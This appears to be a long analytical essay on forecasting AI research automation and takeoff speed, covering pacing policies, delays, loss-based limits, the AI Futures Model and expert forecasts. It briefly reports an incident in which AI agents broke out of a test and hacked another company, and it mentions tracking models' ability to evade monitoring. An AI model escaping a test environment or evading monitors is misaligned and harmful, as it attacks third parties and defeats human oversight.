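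US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary promises. The federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate the most advanced AI, according to CSIS. On September 29, 2026, leaders of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. They promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

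The federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require a government evaluation before a model's release. The evaluators could not block the release, and if they missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The evaluation could also come after the company had used the model in its own research for months.

Some newer proposals cover internal use directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as public releases. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a simpler rule. A company would file a digital fingerprint of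 each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing during a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by using a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favored. A rule with a fixed number of days is harder to abuse this way than one that depends on an official's judgment of what is safe, but it treats dangerous and harmless models the same.

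### The Manchester Compact and limits on American companies

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

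If the G20 adopted the compact in November 2027, time horizons would be about three times as long as a year earlier with a seven-month doubling time, and ten times as long with a 3.6-month doubling time. Countries would still have to turn the principles into rules. Agreeing on principles before writing rules is reasonable under the central projection, but in the fast scenario the British bill could easily come after the acceleration it was meant to govern.

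The AI Futures Project has proposals that could take effect sooner. In July 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with four options for slowing American companies:

- A temporary pause on making the best models more capable. For instance, companies might have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.
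- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so disguising other work as safety would hand the results to competitors.
- A minimum age for models used in AI research, perhaps nine months.
- A limit on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. One example allows an average of about 1% a month.

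The minimum age would matter more the faster AI improves. If time horizons double every seven months, the newest model's time horizon is about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model's, and if they double every 3.6 months, it is nearly six times as long. Someone who doubts a fast takeoff should therefore expect the rule to have little downside.

The project originally considered a well-run limit on risk the best option in principle, though it needed more preparation. By November, Westover (2026) was arguing against one version of this on the project's blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under that version, companies must convince auditors that each model is safe, but nobody yet knows how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under pressure to let progress continue would therefore probably approve dangerous models.

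The project thinks the US government could already impose some form of pacing at short notice, though some measures might require Congress. If so, a fast takeoff would happen too quickly for ordinary lawmaking, but an emergency order might still come in time. Foreign competition is the harder limit. The project estimates that China would catch up about a year after a complete American halt, so the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. An international agreement could allow a much longer delay. The project's own plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

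### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

Companies can also slow down without a law. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not reacting to an incident. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

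It matters much less as an input to a forecast. The median delay to dangerous capabilities in the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

The figure is small because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff and existing models can still run experiments, improve training methods and further train the models they already have. When pretraining begins in January, the company can use whatever it has learned since November, so the new model should be better than the one it would have started six weeks earlier. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers during those weeks.

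A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If AI's help is growing fast enough to double the pace of research in a year, a company whose AI is six weeks behind works about 8% more slowly. If this lasts six weeks, the company loses a little over three days of research.

The delay could be longer if the postponed model would itself have been the first dangerous one, since later improvements would have less time to make up for the late start. It would approach six weeks if experiments and all other research stopped too. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a company has stopped doing and for how long. The project's estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a model of the software loop. If better pretraining matters more than that model assumes, as OpenAI's rapid fall in loss during 2026 might suggest, the real delay would be longer.

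A shorter wait that applies to every model can have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout a takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Using the same project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

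The delay to full automation is about as long as the wait, but the delays to later milestones are longer, because each model helps to build the next. The AI helping with research is always some weeks out of date, so the next model arrives later, and so does its help with the one after that. But researchers can still use the last model that completed its wait, which is only slightly worse, so Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's waiting periods would not add the extra year or two that he hoped pacing might bring.

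Voluntary delays can also mislead anyone who measures progress by public models. If a company released its next model six weeks late without using the extra time to improve it, the model's time horizon would fall about 23% below a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, even though research inside the company had barely slowed. A forecaster who took this for a lasting change in the trend would then underestimate the pace of later progress.

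### Limits tied to pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits on the models themselves, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Loss is a single number that outsiders could check on a shared set of text, so a limit on it would be easier to define than a general promise to be careful. A company with a very efficient training method could get around a limit on computing power by using fewer chips, but it could not get around a limit on loss that way.

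Kaplan replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In one of his examples, given in 凤凰网's news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

OpenAI's history supports the objection. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress made in the nearly three years between them, including the first reasoning models. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed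 to some recent incidents.

Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

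Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company that broke the limit, or waited for others to relax it, could catch up very quickly, because researchers would have kept finding better training methods that they couldn't fully use. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favor the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and a first standard could be improved later.

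Pachocki himself listed among the proposal's problems that it neglects later training, and he suggested other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan wants to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. So the two companies disagree less about whether to measure progress than about how far a limit on loss could be relied on. A limit on loss alone gives forecasters a reason to expect slower pretraining, but only a weak reason to change their predicted date for automated AI research.

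### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many fast forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, makes a similar exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown.

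Such a condition is reasonable, since a slowdown is a political choice that a model of research can't predict. Many of these forecasters are also trying to bring about a slowdown. Jurkovic argues for aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months, through the AI companies or the state of California. He sees federal action as promising only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

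A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks a substantial slowdown is 30% likely, and gives superintelligence by the end of 2028 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance is then 45%, which moves the median past 2028 even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

"If there is no slowdown" can also mean two things. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% chance if nobody intervenes. Governments or companies would stop 60% of fast takeoffs because they would see them coming, but would slow AI in only 10% of other cases. A fast takeoff then happens 20% of the time. Among futures in which nobody intervenes, 31% have a fast takeoff, because interventions prevent many fast takeoffs. All three figures describe the same beliefs and are easy to confuse. Forecasters who predict a fast takeoff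 usually mean the 50% figure.

The condition also makes a forecast harder to score. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2029 and a long international pause has taken place, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong. But the exception should cover only slowdowns large enough to explain the error. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay could explain an error of a few days.

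Central projections usually depend on a similar, unstated condition. Owen's projection for 2030 assumes that companies keep scaling up computing power throughout the decade, which a strict limit on training would prevent. METR's trend line comes from years when few rules limited AI research. Comparing a fast forecast that excludes slowdowns with a central one that includes them would exaggerate the disagreement about the technology.

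Forecasters have little evidence for estimating the chance of a substantial slowdown. Company employees, Amodei and the British government have all called for some form of control, and OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that democratic processes decide the pace of AI innovation. But Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, the White House accord is voluntary, and any country that slows down alone has to worry about its rivals. A central projection that leaves out a possible slowdown is probably too confident, and so is a fast forecast that counts every announced delay as an actual slowdown.

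## Forecasts that give both cases a probability

A single model can produce both a central projection and a fast takeoff. The forecaster simulates AI research, including its feedback loop, thousands of times with different guesses about how strong the loop is. Progress stays near its old trend in some runs and takes off in others, and the share that take off is the model's probability of a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project published a detailed model of this kind in December 2025 and updated its forecasts three times in the next eleven months.

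### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company. The forecaster supplies the expected growth of the company's computing power and human staff, plus estimates of how good AI is now and how quickly it gets better. The simulation then goes around this loop:

1. People and AI agents write the code for experiments. Their combined labor and the available computing power determine how many experiments the company can run.
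2. Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment. It is the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
3. The experiments make the company's software more efficient, though each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
4. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which gives AI better coding skills and better taste.

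The project marks progress with milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Superintelligence is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional.

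The first version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. Forecasters had to choose the shape of the trend and guess what horizon the Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo guessed three years at 80% success. The project prefers a trend that grows faster than exponentially, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the predicted arrival moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030.

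Once AI does all the coding, extra coding labor helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. How fast the takeoff goes then depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median guesses it doesn't, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of runs each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% it takes less than about 70% as long.

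If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about six and a half years if each is 20% longer than the last, but less than ten months if each is 30% shorter. The full model also includes growing computing power, which speeds up the slow case. With Lifland's parameters, 26% of runs go from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip production and the rest of the economy.

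Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same runs. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink by at least about 30%, twice the share among all runs. Some parameters strengthen automation both before and after that point, so evidence for an early date also raises the model's probability of a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, since a later takeoff would start with far more computing power.

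According to the project, data support only some of the parameter values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The 38% therefore mostly reflects Lifland's beliefs about research taste, applied consistently.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* came out eight months before this model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by another member of the team. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. So even at publication, some of the team placed the scenario closer to the fast tail of their forecasts than to the center.

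With median parameters, the December 2025 model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the older model's date of January 2027. New evidence accounted for only about half a year of the difference. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The older model had left out the rising difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated AI's early help. The rest came from slower expected growth in chips and staff, from counting the computing power that experiments need, and from other revised guesses.

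Forecasters outside the project were also moving their dates later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) pushed back its forecast for automated AI research because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Most paths to full automation before 2028 then seemed to need a trend-breaking advance.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, with more data, they had revised this to about 75%. Individual results varied widely. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted.

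The average also depends on how it is calculated. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58–66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 66% of the pace shown in the chart published with the scenario, but that chart contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical path from the team's model.

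The graders convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by that pace. In *AI 2027*, coding is fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takes about 32 months, until late 2027, and at 75% about 28 months, until August 2027. But most of the scenario's dramatic events depend on an acceleration that begins after coding is automated, and the pace of benchmarks and revenue in 2025 provides little evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

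### Shorter dates in April and August 2026

Three months after lengthening its forecast, the AI Futures Project began to shorten it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept METR's time horizon on its faster trend, so both forecasters cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

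That cut shows how much the method depended on a guess. In August the team added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

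This method's weakness is its starting value. Based on METR's developer trial, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, while an April survey of Anthropic's staff had a geometric mean of 4. If the true value was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the Anthropic surveys suggest if their bias is constant, would instead bring the date forward to late 2027.

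The other new method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, to the level the forecasters guess corresponds to the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and time horizon methods all gave similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results.

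The August forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of these distributions are five months apart, while the late ends are forty years apart. All three forecasters considered automated coding in the first half of 2027 a serious possibility. They disagreed mainly about how likely it was that something would delay AI for a long time.

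The same update made takeoffs slower. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better methods, which removes some of the fastest takeoffs. Halstead also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for sequential steps that the model leaves out.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model, the fastest of the three, had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%. In *AI 2027*, AI's boost reaches this level five months later.

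Within a quarter, SAR in 2027 moved from the early tail of the team's forecast to its center. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. By November 10, everyone who worked on the update expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations and with a filtered version of the full model.

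| What the method uses | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
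| Runs of the full model that match a multiplier of 1.7 | Median of February 2027 |

The taste extrapolation assumes the recent pace continues without accelerating and estimates when AI would match the best human researcher. It is therefore an ordinary central projection with a steeper trend line. The labor uplift and automation extrapolations also leave out any further speed-up from AI, which should make their dates too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the uplift date too early. The methods don't provide independent evidence, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic for the same few months.

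To filter, the team kept its August model and parameter guesses unchanged and discarded every run in which AI's multiplier in November was not about 1.7. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 reach that multiplier. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, and SAR arrives in February 2027.

Most of these runs were accelerating very sharply by November. When the team also required the runs to match one more estimate, a multiplier of 1.2 in May, the forecast became noticeably slower, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is gentler than the rise in a typical surviving run.

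The filter also treats 1.7 as if someone had measured it. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace multiplier of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase in pace, AI's own multiplier would be about 1.2, no higher than the value the team assumed for May.

A surprising estimate also warrants some doubt. Suppose a forecaster gave a multiplier of 1.7 or more a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, the chance that it is real is only 25%. To end up much higher, the forecaster has to distrust either the 4% or the 10%. Lifland and colleagues mostly distrust the 4%, and discuss several ways their model might have been wrong. Their doubt is reasonable for a model built largely on guesses, but it also weakens the February date, which comes from the same model's least likely runs. The team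 calls its analysis of the model's errors highly preliminary.

### Objections to the revision

Karthik Tadepalli's simulations met both conditions for a software explosion 49% of the time. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings at first. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people then updated too quickly.

The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone of AI research after SAR, so evidence that AI is speeding up research brings both dates forward. Many people with longer timelines object that getting from SAR to TED-AI depends on something else, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR studied only AI research, so its report should hardly change their minds about TED-AI. This is a good reason to treat the 35–65% estimate as much less secure than the SAR forecast.

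Tadepalli also doubts that AI's labor caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company should give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend multiplies overall progress by 1.24.

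The labor uplift needed to explain the rest seems implausible to Tadepalli. The same model implies that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

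OpenAI's question compares new AI with AI from late 2025, not with having no AI, so it understates AI's total help. But that is close to the right comparison for explaining a speed-up that began in late 2025. A larger problem is that Tadepalli's two factors, 1.24 and 1.12, multiply to about 1.4, which is within METR's range but well below its central estimate of 2. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than OpenAI's survey implies, but the two factors probably explain the whole acceleration only if METR also overestimated it.

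Google DeepMind's return to the frontier in the autumn of 2026 is further evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide which company leads. DeepMind's public models caught up even though its own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models.

### What other forecasters are predicting

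Forecasts of "AGI" or "superintelligence" often describe different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the arrival of a capability from its effects on the physical world and from the point at which people can no longer change the outcome. Forecasters also have different capabilities in mind, as two co-founders of DeepMind show. Shane Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can. Such an AI might be a poor AI researcher. Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, a test that most experts would fail.

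Legg's forecast comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and the forecasting group Sentinel's comes from Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the forecast of Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

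| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the thinking a typical person can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, with no slowdown |
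| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg's 65% is for a much less demanding milestone than the AI Futures Project's dates, so it gives them little support. It also isn't much of an update, since Legg has given human-level AI about even odds by 2028 since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project. Christiano's one in three is a more extreme forecast than Legg's, despite the lower number, because his event is far more demanding.

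Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at just under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR had arrived by the end of 2028.

### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil did not

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing that view. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in the autumn of 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that AI shows little sign of an ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel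 replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models better.

Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas says researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because many of the ideas it combines were already around. A persistent system that knows every nearby field might find many such combinations. The analogy with proofs is weakest when it comes to testing ideas. Checking a proof takes little compute, but a company may need a large training run to find out whether a new method works at scale, so AI can't search through methods as freely as it searches through proofs.

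Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the software loop. A software explosion requires AI to keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. To compress something like ten years of progress into six months, the loop also has to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give such an explosion a high probability, and puts it at 10–20% over the next three years.

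Anthropic's stock of chips was growing fast throughout the period that METR studied, so the evidence from the company shows only that AI can speed up research when computing power is also increasing. It does not settle whether the loop would continue for long on a fixed stock of chips, and estimates of r for that case are still on both sides of 1.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot afterwards. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. So he thinks automated researchers will solve the shortage of data, which Erdil sees as a limit on what they can do.

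A software explosion is in the tail of Erdil's forecast and at the center of Kokotajlo's, but their probabilities are not very far apart. Moving from Erdil's 20% to Kokotajlo's 50% takes evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. They agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a plan.

Erdil's figures also show how one person can give both cases a probability. If an explosion would bring full automation soon after, a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year after that. The yearly risk is highest in the next two years, but most of the probability lies later. This early peak depends on the upper end of Erdil's range and disappears if the chance is only 10% over three years.

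### Expert panels

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their forecast to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was a doubling, which is short of the threefold increase the panel considered. No large panel has published forecasts since that assessment.

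A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 47% chance to moderate progress. Even in the moderate scenario, AI runs semi-autonomous research laboratories. The scenarios describe how capable AI is in 2030, not how suddenly it got there, so the 14% is not a probability of a fast takeoff.

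Panels like these have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to move a panel's dates earlier. But progress over those 18 months was fast and still not a takeoff, so the scores don't show whose takeoff forecasts are right.

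## The argument that the fast case cannot be dismissed

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that a software explosion is likely enough for society to need a plan. The argument for this has four parts. Nobody knows the returns to research effort, r, well enough to be confident that r is below 1. AI progress has sped up, which a feedback loop would help to explain. Forecasters' models may be wrong, and events in 2026 surprised some of the people who built those models. Finally, preparing unnecessarily may do much less harm than being unprepared for a takeoff.

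### Uncertainty about a threshold

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that r is 0.8, so that a fully automated loop would gradually slow down. This is a fairly skeptical guess. Of the central estimates that Tadepalli collects, only the one for computer chess, 0.83, is below 1. Suppose also that the forecaster's relative uncertainty is as large as Tadepalli's uncertainty about efficiency returns. If the logarithm of r follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is then about 0.44, and the chance that r exceeds 1 is:

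P(r > 1) = 1 − Φ(ln(1/0.8) / 0.44) = 1 − Φ(0.51) ≈ 31%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Someone who expects the loop to fade should therefore still give it almost a one-in-three chance of accelerating. The table shows the same calculation for other best guesses and amounts of uncertainty.

| Best guess for r | Standard deviation 0.22 | Standard deviation 0.44 | Standard deviation 0.88 |
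|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 22% |
| 0.2 | Almost 0 | 0.01% | 3% |

The bottom row is close to Naam's view, if his claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak also holds after full automation. That view would justify dismissing acceleration only for someone who knows r to within a factor of about two. Naam does not claim to know it that well. He writes that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the field needs better data.

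The probability in this calculation comes from uncertainty about r. For any best guess below 1, a forecaster who knows less about r gets a higher chance of acceleration. That is how probabilities should work if the stated uncertainty reflects what the forecaster knows, but it means the 31% is not evidence that r is high. A good measurement of r could move the probability close to zero or one.

An r above 1 is not enough for a fast takeoff, because AI must first take over the research. If full automation by 2030 has a 60% chance, independent of r, the 31% falls to about 18%. Growth would also accelerate very little with r just above 1, and requiring r to exceed 1.2 lowers the 18% to about 11%. But the jump in research labor at full automation could compress a few years of progress into one even if r were below 1, so the 11% is neither an estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff nor an upper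 limit on it. The calculation does show that a skeptical best guess for r is not enough to make that chance negligible.

### Learning from the speed-up

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before the speed-up, a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a self-sustaining loop, meaning one that would accelerate once AI did all the research. If such a loop exists, the forecaster thinks a speed-up like the recent one had a 60% chance of appearing by now. The figure is well below 100% because even a strong loop is hard to see while people still do most of the work. If q is the chance of the same speed-up without such a loop, the new probability is:

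P(loop, given the speed-up) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × q)

| Chance of the speed-up without a loop (q) | Probability of a loop afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 40% | 14% |

The dispute over what caused the speed-up is therefore largely about the value of q. Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning, a backlog of ideas or extra computing power could easily have produced the speed-up should give q a high value. Cotra, who calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, presumably gives it a low one. Outsiders can't settle the dispute while METR's reasons stay redacted.

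A forecaster who can't decide between the three values should average them before applying the rule. With equal weights, q is 20% and the probability of a loop is 25%. Averaging the three final probabilities instead would give 34%, which is too high.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice, because METR's time horizon, the ECI and Anthropic's AECI all measure overlapping abilities of overlapping sets of models. If a forecaster with a q of 15% treated two of them as independent, the probability of a loop would rise to 64% instead of 31%. The starting probability matters just as much. With the same q, a forecaster who started at 1% instead of 10% would end at only 4%.

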